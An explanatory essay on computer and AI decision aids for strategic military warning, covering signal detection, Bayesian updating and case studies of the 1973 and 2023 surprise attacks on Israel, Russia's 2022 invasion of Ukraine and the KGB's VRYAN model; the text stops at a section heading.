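# AI Decision Support for Strategic Warning: Adversary Deception and Assumptions That Resist Evidence

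## What strategic warning is, and where machines come in

Strategic warning is notice of a possible major attack or crisis that reaches leaders early enough for them to act. Intelligence services made it a separate specialism only after the Second World War, when the memory of Pearl Harbor and new long-range weapons made an undeclared first strike seem both possible and ruinous. A warning aid is a computer system that gathers, weighs or summarises evidence for the people who judge whether a threat is coming.

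Strategic warning is harder than ordinary prediction for two reasons. The adversary may be manufacturing some of the evidence, and the people who built the decision aid or read its output may be so sure no attack is coming that true evidence doesn't change their minds. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. An aid that discards suspicious reports will discard some true ones too, but if it keeps every report, the adversary can easily mislead it with false ones.

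### Warning, forecasting and the missile alarm

The fullest account of warning analysis is *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), an abridgement of a classified 1970s textbook by a US analyst who specialised in the field from 1949 to 1980. Grabo uses "tactical warning" only for the moment when attacking forces are already moving towards their target and a radar or front-line commander can detect them. In missile warning, the extreme case, sensors detect a launch and leaders have minutes to respond. The question is a physical one, whether the object on the screen is a missile. Strategic warning instead concerns a decision, which the adversary may not have made yet.

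There is less agreement on how far ahead a warning must look to count as strategic. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a study of the field for the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) found definitions that contradict one another. The Pentagon's 2017 warning handbook put strategic warning at months to years before the event, operational warning at days to weeks, and tactical warning at hours or less. Proctor would drop these terms, partly because an agency can use a time window to avoid responsibility for an awkward problem. That objection does not apply to Grabo's usage, in which a strategic warning tells leaders that an attack is likely but leaves open how soon it will come.

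Analysts overlooked that difference in 1968. By about 1 August, US intelligence had concluded that Soviet forces were ready to invade Czechoslovakia. When Moscow and Prague then reached a shaky political agreement and no invasion came, analysts began to give the threat less weight, although the Soviet capability was still growing. The invasion began on 20 August. The analysts had treated the passing of an expected date as stronger evidence against an attack than it was.

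Forecasting is a narrower task than warning. A forecaster takes a set question, such as who will win an election, and assigns a probability to the answer. A warning analyst must first find the question and later convey the answer, because in Grabo's view a warning doesn't exist until a policymaker has received it and recognized it as a warning. Proctor adds that warning analysts must consider what is possible, even when it is not the most likely outcome. This is in tension with Grabo's view that one of the most common "crimes" of warning is to list several courses of action without judging which is most likely. Analysts can satisfy both by first searching widely for possibilities and then estimating their probabilities, and a machine could help with either step.

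### Indicators

Warning is based on indicators, which are observable events, such as a mobilisation, that are more likely if the adversary is preparing an attack. US agencies began compiling lists of indicators around 1948. The lists draw on what any army must do before it fights, the doctrine of the particular state, and what that state did in its last real crisis. Grabo reserved the word "indication" for information that one of these steps is actually under way. The distinction is useful because it separates the list, which is a theory about the adversary, from facts or supposed facts about what the adversary is doing.

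Grabo recognised that even a large mobilisation would involve only a small part of a long indicator list, and that collectors would see only some of those indicators. Agencies once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but most stopped because events repeatedly didn't follow that order. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for three months. A program built around the old time phases would have misclassified their move.

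No single indicator settles whether war is coming. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a planning session in which officers tried for more than 90 minutes to agree on an unmistakable sign of coming war. Each time an officer offered a definition, the others objected.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Evidence comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much of it justifies an alarm. A high threshold risks a miss, which is a failure to warn of a real attack, while a low one brings false alarms. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of this choice, grew out of wartime radar. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes it as a framework for judgements based on noisy, imperfect evidence, and *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) applied it to intelligence work.

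Signal detection theory distinguishes two things that the percentage of correct answers combines: how well the evidence separates attack from no attack, and where the observer sets the threshold for raising an alarm. The usual measure of separation, d′, converts the hit rate (the share of attacks caught) and the false alarm rate (the share of quiet periods with an alarm) into standard-deviation units and subtracts the second from the first. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′.

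Suppose that 1 month in 200 precedes an attack, or about one attack every 17 years, and that an aid catches 90% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet months. Over 2,000 months, the aid will catch 9 of 10 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms in the 1,990 quiet months. So about 9 alarms in 109, or 1 in 12, will be right.

In the table, only this hypothetical aid's threshold changes. Its d′ stays at about 2.9, under the textbook assumption that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal spread.

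| Threshold | Attacks caught | Quiet months with a false alarm | True and false alarms in 2,000 months | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.17% | 5 and 3 | about 6 in 10 |
| As above | 90% | 5% | 9 and 100 | about 1 in 12 |
| Lax | 99% | 27% | 10 and 537 | about 1 in 55 |

The strict setting makes an alarm worth heeding but misses half the wars. The lax one misses almost none, but it raises an alarm in more than one month in four, and few leaders would keep listening. Only evidence that better distinguishes the months before an attack from other months can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. Alarms are so often wrong mainly because attacks are rare. If 1 month in 60 preceded an attack, the same aid at the middle threshold would be right in nearly 1 alarm in 4.

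Organisations move their thresholds, and McClelland suspects that they do so after disasters. In May 1987, the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet in the Persian Gulf without treating it as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, also in the Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. McClelland sees the same shift between the missed attacks of September 2001 and the later false alarm over Iraqi weapons. This explanation of the cases is conjecture, but laboratory experiments show that people shift their thresholds when the relative penalties for misses and false alarms change.

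Whether a warning counts as a false alarm can also depend on how long one waits for the event. In October 1969 US analysts began to forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. After eight weeks they dropped the forecast, which they still believed but their readers had begun to question. They renewed it in mid-January, and the offensive came in mid-February. The autumn warnings were false alarms if scored month by month but correct if scored over the whole dry season. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) objects to sorting warnings into plain successes and failures, and the Laos case gives that objection some support. Anyone who trains or tests a warning aid has to choose a time window, and that choice affects the aid's score.

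### Priors, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the same 1 in 12 in a form that shows where the number comes from. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before anyone considers the new evidence. A prior of 1 in 200 is odds of 1 to 199. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. For the aid's alarm that is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The rule multiplies the two:

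posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1/199) × 18 = 18/199

Odds of 18 to 199 are a probability of 8.3%, so an attack is far more likely than it was before the alarm, but still unlikely. The absence of an alarm is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, which lowers the chance of an attack from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,900.

Evidence whose ratio is far from 1 is diagnostic, meaning it separates the hypotheses. A troop movement that happens as often in quiet years as before wars has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate, however alarming the photographs look. A second alarm with a ratio of 18 would bring the odds to 324 to 199, a probability of 62%, but only if it is independent of the first. Two reports of the same staged exercise are not independent and should count as one piece of evidence.

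No evidence can revise a prior of zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. By contrast, five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, would raise a prior of one in a million to odds of nearly 2 to 1 in favour. Few designers would enter a zero on purpose, but a hypothesis gets one when someone leaves it off the list, or when a model estimates the chance of an event from records in which the event never happened.

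Grabo, who wrote when agencies were trying out such methods, valued the discipline they imposed more than the arithmetic. Analysts who use them have to weigh each item of evidence against every hypothesis, not just the one they favour, and studies found that they revised their odds more in response to strong evidence than they did when relying on intuition. But the inputs are still opinions. Grabo also doubted that the methods would protect against deception and thought they might make matters worse, because an analyst who has spotted a deception must reject a whole body of indications that look reliable, or take them to mean the opposite.

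### Planted evidence and discounted evidence

Denial means hiding true signals from an observer, and deception means producing false ones to mislead them. Israel used both before the Six-Day War of June 1967. It kept its decision to attack secret, and on the last weekend before the war it gave several thousand soldiers leave while its defence minister talked in public about diplomacy. An Egyptian analyst who took the leave at face value would have given it a likelihood ratio well below 1, as evidence of peace. One who suspected a ruse should have given it little weight, or even read it as a sign of war. Proctor quotes the historian Michael Handel's conclusion that, because analysts must treat true and false information the same way, "all that exists is noise, not signals". How far that pessimism is justified depends on how hard particular signals are to fake.

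The other danger, the fixed assumption, does not depend on deception by the adversary. It is a belief, built into an organisation or a model, that new evidence cannot change. According to the foreword to *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2022), an online edition of a 1999 book by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, such beliefs survive because analysts run new information through the model they already have instead of using it to test the model's premises. More information then does little good. Grabo described a cruder form, in which analysts who thought an attack unlikely played down the evidence of a massive build-up or left it out of their reports. Both dangers were present in the surprise attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023.

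A machine can also have fixed assumptions, and a likely place for them is its baseline, the record or model of normal behaviour. Anomaly detection is the family of methods that flag departures from the baseline. An adversary can shift the baseline by holding the same large exercise every spring, so that a mobilisation for war looks like one more exercise. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its data are corrupt, have shifted since its training, or were chosen by an adversary.

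### The kinds of warning aid

The simplest warning aid is a weighted indicator list. Each item has a weight, the program adds the weights of the items that collectors have seen, and a high total means danger. If the weights are the logarithms of likelihood ratios, and the items are independent of one another under each hypothesis, adding them applies Bayes' rule. If the weights are guesses, the total is also a guess, however precise it looks. The KGB's VRYAN model of the 1980s also used weighted factors, but to calculate Soviet power relative to American power, and a low figure meant danger.

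Statistical conflict models learn from records of past wars, coups and unrest. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a study from a US policy group and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, sorts them by output. Models that give each country a risk score can look years ahead, though policymakers already know some of what the scores show, such as that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Models that predict an uncertain outcome, such as the result of a scheduled election, can look weeks or months ahead. Models that predict where an event will happen work over days or weeks, and only for regions that somebody is already watching closely. More exact outputs therefore come with shorter notice, which is a drawback for strategic warning.

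Anomaly detectors use records of ordinary days as a baseline and look for departures from it in data such as satellite images and the movements of people. They don't need examples of past attacks, which are scarce, but they are vulnerable to anyone who can influence what an ordinary day looks like. The newest kind of aid is the language-model assistant, which reads and summarises reports, drafts scenarios and proposes hypotheses that the analyst had not considered. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that generative models are less susceptible than people to the same cognitive biases. Designers should test that claim experimentally before relying on it.

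In April 2025 the same authors judged that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the main obstacles they listed lie outside the model: conflict data sets mostly contain only dozens or hundreds of cases, leaders decide on impulse, and adversaries hide or poison the data.

Real surprise attacks are too few to serve as a test set, so evidence about warning aids has to come from several kinds of source. Historical cases show how organisations failed when facing real deception, but it is easier to pick out the signals that mattered in hindsight, and a handful of cases gives no error rate. Theory can establish what follows from an assumption, such as a prior of zero, but not how often people make it. Tests of detectors do yield error rates, though usually against a less capable opponent than a general staff. Experiments on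 analysts and language models can isolate a single cause, in tasks far smaller than a crisis. War games restore some of the pressure and interaction of a crisis, but their results depend heavily on the designers' rules. Accounts of systems in use come from the real setting, though often from the people who built or bought the system, and the worst failures may stay classified for decades.

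## Case reports: the surprise attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces on the Suez Canal and the Golan Heights and achieved almost complete surprise. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke through Israel's border fence, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251. Each time, Israeli intelligence had a settled belief about why the enemy would not attack, and the enemy deliberately encouraged it. Official inquiries followed both attacks, so outsiders can see more than usual of the evidence the analysts had and how they interpreted it.

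### 1973: a belief that had once been true

Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, wrote the national estimate of the risk of war. In 1973 that estimate rested on two assumptions, which Israelis later called "the concept". The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, above all at the airfields, which required long-range bombers or missiles that it lacked. The second was that Syria would not fight a major war without Egypt. Aman therefore thought an attack on either front was unlikely until Egypt acquired such weapons.

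The concept had good evidence behind it. It matched what Egypt's leaders thought after their defeat in 1967, and a highly placed Egyptian source had given Israel documents that supported it. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his commanders that Egypt would fight with the weapons it had. He wanted a limited war, in which the army would seize a strip of the canal's east bank under cover of anti-aircraft missiles to force a diplomatic settlement. Egypt did not need to reach Israel's airfields for that, but Aman continued to assume that Egypt would not attack until it had bombers that could.

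Sadat's staff could not hide an army on the canal, but they could make its presence look innocent. Egypt called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times in 1973. In the spring, reports pointed to an attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence (Aman), thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, raised readiness at considerable cost. No attack came, which improved Zeira's reputation and made the next alarm harder to justify. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat postponed a real attack or staged a bluff.

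Egypt disguised its final preparations as an exercise that began on 1 October. Egypt also let it be known that officers could take leave for a pilgrimage to Mecca, and on 4 October it sent some reservists home. On the morning of the attack, Egyptian soldiers sat fishing by the canal in view of the Israeli posts.

Israel saw a great deal all the same, and Aman had an answer for each item.

| What Israel saw | How Aman explained it |
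|---|---|
| Syria massed tanks and guns near the Golan Heights in September | Syria feared more Israeli strikes after losing a dozen jets in an air battle on 13 September |
| King Hussein of Jordan told the prime minister, Golda Meir, on 25 September that Syrian forces were in position to attack | Syria would not fight without Egypt |
| Egypt moved troops, guns and bridging equipment to the canal | It was holding its autumn exercise |
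| The Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria on 4 and 5 October | Moscow had quarrelled with its clients, or feared an Israeli attack |

Each explanation was reasonable by itself, but they all had to be true at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each army masses at its border in one quiet month in ten, for reasons unrelated to the other's. Both would then mass in one quiet month in a hundred, but almost always before a joint attack. Seeing both build-ups together therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 100, which raises the probability of a joint attack from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 3. Egypt's repeated mobilisations had weakened this evidence. If its army masses in half of all quiet months, the ratio falls to 20 and the probability to about 9%.

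Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer at Southern Command, correctly argued in two papers at the start of October that the exercise was cover for war. His superior did not forward them to Aman's headquarters. On 5 October Aman described the Egyptian build-up in detail in a long report and conceded that it looked offensive. But Aman concluded that the probability of war was low because Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed. Photographs of the canal could not show whether that was true.

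Aman also had covert listening devices in Egypt, the "special means", intended for such a moment. Zeira held off using them for most of that week, while Elazar later said he had believed they were working. Zeira's part in this is still disputed. A device that is off is silent whether or not war is coming, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. If a working device would pick up war preparations four times in five, someone who thinks it is on will give its silence a ratio of 0.2 and wrongly cut a 20% estimate of war to about 5%.

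On the night of 5 October 1973, Israel's source in Cairo finally warned that war would begin the next day. The army had only a matter of hours to call up reserves, instead of the 48 hours that Aman had promised.

The Agranat Commission, a state inquiry led by the president of the Supreme Court, issued its first report in April 1974. It found that Aman had received ample warning and had explained it away because it clung to the concept. The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and several other officers, but did not find Meir or the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, directly responsible. It also recommended that more than one body produce national estimates. Aman later set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view.

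### 2023: the belief that Hamas was deterred

That unit still existed fifty years later. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) recalls that shortly before Hamas attacked, senior officials marked the anniversary of the 1973 war with speeches about how thoroughly intelligence had changed.

The army released findings from its inquiries in February 2025. The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel* lists the beliefs that investigators identified: that Gaza was a lesser threat than Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement; that Hamas did not want a large war, and better living conditions would make it want one even less; that the fighting of May 2021 had deterred Hamas and destroyed much of its tunnel network; that its rockets were the main danger, because the fence would stop an invasion; and that intelligence would give early warning if Hamas did plan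 something large. Like Aman's promise of 48 hours' warning in 1973, this last belief made the others feel safe to hold, because with a warning assured there seemed to be no need to prepare for being wrong.

Israel had obtained an outline of Hamas's plan in 2018 and a detailed version in May 2022, and named the plan "Jericho Wall". The Jewish Virtual Library describes a plan in which rockets would cover the assault while drones and snipers knocked out surveillance cameras, and fighters would then cross on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, an account of later testimony, most senior officers who discussed the document thought it described the forces Hamas hoped to build one day. The Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022. That November, a Southern Command summary of about 60 pages gave one page to a large above-ground assault, which it called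 a "raid". Some officers who read the plan in the year before the attack never learned that its core dated from 2018. They therefore did not know that Hamas had been working on it for five years, which was perhaps the strongest evidence that it was serious.

The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, did not hear of Jericho Wall until after the attack. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that Southern Command's worst case was an incursion by about 70 people, whereas about 5,000 came.

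The clearest dissent came from a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, whom most accounts call "V". In July 2023 she warned that a Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan. Her argument treated the exercise as diagnostic evidence, because a document may be only an aspiration, but forces that have rehearsed it can carry it out when ordered. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an email she wrote shortly before the attack: "It is no longer a plan only on paper." The Gaza Division's intelligence officer called her scenario "completely imaginary" and in late September put off discussing it until after the Sukkot holiday, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. Hamas attacked as the holiday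 season ended. The article also reports that someone else in the email exchange had pointed out that the 1973 scenario had seemed imaginary too.

### Where Israel stopped looking

Hanauer and Connell, in a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, found that Israeli officials had also moved intelligence resources away from Gaza because they ranked other threats higher. Unit 8200 had reportedly stopped monitoring Hamas fighters' handheld radios about a year before the attack. Israel had few human sources in Gaza. According to WBHM's *What went wrong?*, the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, blamed this partly on an operation that Hamas had exposed in 2018.

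The Gaza border fence carried cameras and sensors, and confidence in it led the army to station fewer troops behind it, although its designers had meant it for riots and small incursions. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Roni Numa, a retired general who is investigating how the army handled Jericho Wall, was shocked to find a similar confidence in technology in intelligence units, where "very serious people" thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners fluent in Arabic. The software transcribes the words, but a listener who knows the speakers can also tell whether they are boasting or giving an order.

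The remark is the closest thing to public evidence about an AI warning aid in this failure, but it is weak. Numa made it at a museum event and gave no figure for how much the software missed. V had understood Hamas's exercises well enough, but officers above her did not act on her warning.

### What Hamas did with the belief

Hamas behaved as Israel's theory predicted. It negotiated over work and money, and it stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and a smaller Gaza group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the last of them in May 2023. In the month before the attack, it revived protests at the fence, which also gave it cover to plant explosives there. Zitun recounts in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* that 24 hours of complete quiet followed, which intelligence did not flag as suspicious. A group would be quiet whether it had nothing planned or was about to launch a surprise attack.

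On the night before the 2023 attack, Hamas operatives activated Israeli SIM cards, some fighters disappeared into tunnels, and intelligence picked up indications of rocket launches. Officers held several assessments but, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025), did not use all the sources they had. In July 2022, Yaron Finkelman, then head of military operations, had concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise in only two ways: by disguising its preparations as a drill, or by letting Israel mistake them for fear of an Israeli attack. At 3 a.m. on 7 October, as head of Southern Command, he reportedly fell back on the same two explanations, even though he had foreseen that Hamas could exploit them. Aman had made the same mistakes in 1973, when it explained Egypt's preparations as a drill and Syria's as fear of an Israeli attack.

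In the weeks before the 2023 attack, the Israeli army set up red teams, groups assigned to challenge the prevailing view, and asked them to re-examine the belief that Hamas was deterred. The teams reported at the end of September and largely agreed with that belief. Further conclusions were due in November.

### What the inquiries found

The army's intelligence inquiry of February 2025 described an "illusion of certainty" and a directorate that preferred harmony to debate. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the army, like the Agranat Commission, found that Israel had underestimated the enemy, missed warning signs and been unready to fight. The criticism that Israel relied too heavily on technological surveillance is newer.

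A panel of former officers under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 of the army's investigations, some of which it judged unsatisfactory. It interviewed about 80 people and reported in November 2025. Israel National News lists the six causes it identified:

- a mistaken picture of the threat from Hamas;
- intelligence that misunderstood the threat and gave no sufficient warning;
- a failure to engage with Jericho Wall;
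- a flawed organisational and operational culture;
- a lasting gap between the threats the army defined and the forces it prepared to meet them;
- poor decisions and deployment on the night itself.

The panel said outright that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise. This appears to conflict with one of the army's own investigations, which concluded that nobody, even at the lowest level, had seen "any sign of this event in advance". The two findings are consistent only if "this event" means an attack on that particular morning. Israel had the plan, evidence of rehearsals and an analyst who put them together, but it did not have a date, which strategic warning rarely includes.

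In late November 2025, the army assigned Numa to investigate the handling of Jericho Wall because Turgeman's panel had found that nobody had done so properly. Fabian's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel* reports a two-month deadline. In July 2026 the investigation was still unfinished, and Numa described it as only "beginning to understand" the failure. The testimony about the red teams and about the officers who did not know the plan's age comes from that inquiry, as does the finding that only two or three junior analysts insisted that Hamas could carry the plan out.

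### How the assumption and the deception worked together

In both years, analysts relied on an assumption they already held to decide which evidence was noise. In 1973 they assumed Egypt could not fight yet, so they concluded that its troops on the canal were exercising. In 2023 they assumed Hamas was deterred, so they treated its invasion plan as an aspiration. They explained the contrary evidence rather than ignoring it, and because each explanation was plausible, they kept the assumption.

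The assumption then guided intelligence collection. An agency that expects no attack from Gaza moves its linguists elsewhere, hears less, and can take the silence as confirmation. The adversary only had to behave as the assumption predicted, which is far easier than creating a false belief from nothing. Egypt did this by holding military exercises, and Hamas by showing restraint. Either behavior would also have shifted an AI program's baseline for normal activity.

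One army investigation described the enemy's deception as operating over years on three levels: strategic, operational and tactical. But an army has reasons to stress the enemy's cunning, and Siman-Tov and V faced the same deception and were not fooled. In the English summary it gave NPR for *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the army made the more modest claim that deception "reinforced" a perception Israel already had, which better describes deception's role in both 1973 and 2023.

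The cases differ in how far doubt had spread. Milshtein quotes Uri Bar-Joseph, a leading scholar of the 1973 failure, who says that many people inside Aman warned of war that year and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Hanauer and Connell count more dissenters in 2023, including numerous junior analysts and the young women who watched the border cameras. Both accounts may be right, since the 2023 dissenters were mostly too junior to write the estimate. Removing one stubborn chief might have changed the outcome in 1973 but would probably have done little in 2023.

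### Ukraine, 2022: a warning that came true

In autumn 2021, US intelligence concluded that Russia was planning a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. President Biden sent the CIA's director to Moscow in early November to say that the United States knew of the plan, and a month later officials told reporters that Russia could soon have up to 175,000 troops in place. The invasion began on 24 February 2022, so leaders had more than three months' notice.

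Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia used several of Egypt's methods. It massed troops near the border in the spring of 2021 and then pulled many of them back. It described its winter deployment in Belarus as an exercise, and on 15 February it announced that some units were returning to base. US officials replied that Russia was still adding troops. On 3 February, they had also said publicly that Moscow was preparing a staged video of a Ukrainian attack as a pretext. That warning made practical use of a deception hypothesis (an explicit hypothesis that the adversary is staging some of the evidence), because it told people beforehand what false evidence to expect. US warnings continued after 16 February, a widely reported date for the invasion, passed quietly, whereas analysts had relaxed during the 1968 crisis over Czechoslovakia.

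France is the most useful comparison. Washington shared much of its intelligence with allies, yet the head of the French armed forces, General Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French services had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. The concept of 1973 rested on the same reasoning, that the enemy would not attack because the observer judged an attack not to be worthwhile. The Americans and the French drew different conclusions from much the same evidence because they started from different assumptions.

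It is less clear that the Americans reasoned better in general. They judged Russia's intentions correctly but badly overestimated its army, expecting Kyiv to fall within days. They also had an easier target, because Russia could not hide well over 100,000 troops and their field hospitals from satellites, while Hamas needed only a few thousand men who already lived near the fence. And the warning did not prevent the war. If the visit to Moscow had persuaded Vladimir Putin to call off the invasion, many people would now remember the warning as a false alarm.

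### How far the cases can be trusted

Hindsight affects even the list of missed signals. One of the army's inquiries included a Hamas television drama whose scenes resembled the attack. Armed groups regularly broadcast fantasies of victory, so before October 2023 the series would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it was about as likely to air whether or not an attack was coming. V's evidence about rehearsals is much stronger because she wrote down what it meant before the attack.

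The choice of cases is also misleading. Inquiries follow disasters, so the record contains the warnings that officials wrongly dismissed but few that they dismissed correctly. Israel had expected a similar cross-border assault from Hezbollah for years, and none came. Treating every rehearsed plan as a coming attack would have alerted Israel to the Hamas attack, but it would also have produced a constant false alarm about Hezbollah. Hanauer and Connell argue that Israel would probably have prevented or contained the Hamas attack if it had properly analysed and acted on the intelligence it already had. This is plausible because the border was so thinly guarded, but it cannot be tested.

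The Israeli army has not published its inquiries in full, and press reports disagree on details such as when in 2022 and 2023 Hamas nearly carried out the plan.

The accounts disagree more seriously about who was at fault. The army's inquiries concentrate on perception and intelligence. Hanauer and Connell describe two leadership failures, that ministers put other threats first and that commanders would not question their own beliefs. Numa stresses the loss of people who knew the enemy's language and culture. These explanations call for different remedies. An aid that keeps contrary evidence in view might help if analysts misread good evidence, but it would help much less if ministers had already decided where to look. The finding that Israel had enough intelligence counts against a shortage of data as the main cause, but it does not rule out the other explanations.

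No inquiry so far has had the authority to settle this. Turgeman examined only the army's internal investigations, and Numa's mandate excludes politicians. In November 2026 Israel's new parliament took a first step towards a state commission, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). Al Majalla's *The fight over Israel's October 7 inquiry* (2026) predicts that any such panel will fault more officers than ministers, as the Agranat Commission did.

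## Case reports: the KGB's VRYAN model and false missile alarms

Israel's failures began with a belief that the enemy would not attack. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, assumed instead that the United States might attack once it was strong enough, and built that assumption into a computer program called VRYAN.

Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. But its account of the model relies on secret sources whose identities censors removed before release, and the board qualified many of the details with "reportedly".

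### A measure of strength used as a warning of attack

VRYAN is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could not assess the balance between the superpowers without such a model. The program held about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves.

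The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale. KGB experts thought their country would be safe from an American first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, which they regarded as critical, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. In 1984 the score was 45. A partly censored passage in the board's report mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the model.

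All 40,000 elements, as far as the board could tell, served to measure relative strength. The KGB's analysts supplied the link between strength and danger themselves, by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. The law of total probability shows where that assumption sits:

P(attack) = P(superiority) × P(attack given superiority) + P(no superiority) × P(attack given no superiority)

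The model's data could change its estimate of P(superiority). But the model used a fixed assumption for P(attack given superiority), the term that depends on American intentions, so no input could count against hostile intent. A bad Soviet harvest could lower the score and raise the apparent danger of an American attack, even if nobody in Washington had done anything. Good evidence that American leaders had ruled out a first strike would not have changed the score.

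The missing term could have been roughly estimated from history. The United States had a clear nuclear lead for roughly 20 years after 1945, including four years in which it alone had the bomb, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has not happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Twenty years without an attack therefore give a 1 in 22 chance of an attack in the next year, and each further year without one lowers the figure. The estimate is crude, because the years were not independent trials and the Soviet army in Europe may have deterred an attack. Still, it expresses the assumption as a number that can be updated with evidence, which VRYAN did not do.

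VRYAN may have measured strength quite well. The board thought an accurate model would have shown that the Soviet Union was highly vulnerable. US simulations suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. Someone who tested the program against the real military balance might therefore have found little wrong with it. The board also suspected that a numerical score appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

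### How Project RYaN rewarded alarm

The KGB also ran a worldwide collection effort to look for direct signs of an attack. Historians usually call this effort Project RYaN, but the board used the name VRYAN for both the effort and the model. Yuri Andropov, who then headed the KGB and became Soviet leader in late 1982, announced the effort to KGB officers in May 1981. Moscow asked its stations abroad to watch military bases and government offices, as well as banks, slaughterhouses, blood drives and the movement of gold on Wall Street.

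In February 1983 KGB headquarters in Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. Most of the officers in London doubted that an attack was near, but they sent what headquarters seemed to want. In March 1984 they cabled Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority report "of strategic importance". The same month, headquarters praised the London station for a report on a local campaign for blood donors. Headquarters asked for alarming reports, took them as grounds for alarm and asked for more, which Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment".

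An officer who has to send something alarming every fortnight will do so in peacetime as well as before a war, so the reports have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose headquarters instead gave each report a ratio of 1.2 and treated a year's 26 reports as independent. The combined ratio would be 1.2^26, or about 114. That would raise the estimated probability of an attack from 1 in 200 to more than 1 in 3, even if none of the reports contained a true sign of war.

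*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents, with commentary, papers on the project kept by the Stasi, the East German secret police. They include a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators. Some were based on the assumption that NATO would prepare for war as the Warsaw Pact would, for instance by slaughtering cattle in large numbers. The KGB and the Stasi also knew a good deal about NATO's procedures for detecting a Soviet attack, but they decided that the same procedures could help NATO launch an attack of its own. They could therefore treat evidence that NATO was worried about its defence as evidence that it meant to attack.

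The two services do not seem to have ranked or weighted the 292 indicators of an attack, although the KGB had 40,000 weights for national strength. The surviving files do not show how many indicators had to appear before anyone would raise an alarm. Nate Jones, who wrote part of the commentary, thinks the full catalogue looks more rational than earlier accounts suggested. For example, Soviet watchers had identified the aircraft from which a US president would command a nuclear war. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, saw the danger of relying on a checklist and urged constant review of whether events amounted to a crisis.

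The reporting continued long after the tension had eased. In September 1987 the KGB noted NATO's elimination of nuclear missiles in a monthly report on indicators of a sudden nuclear missile attack.

### Did Soviet leaders believe it?

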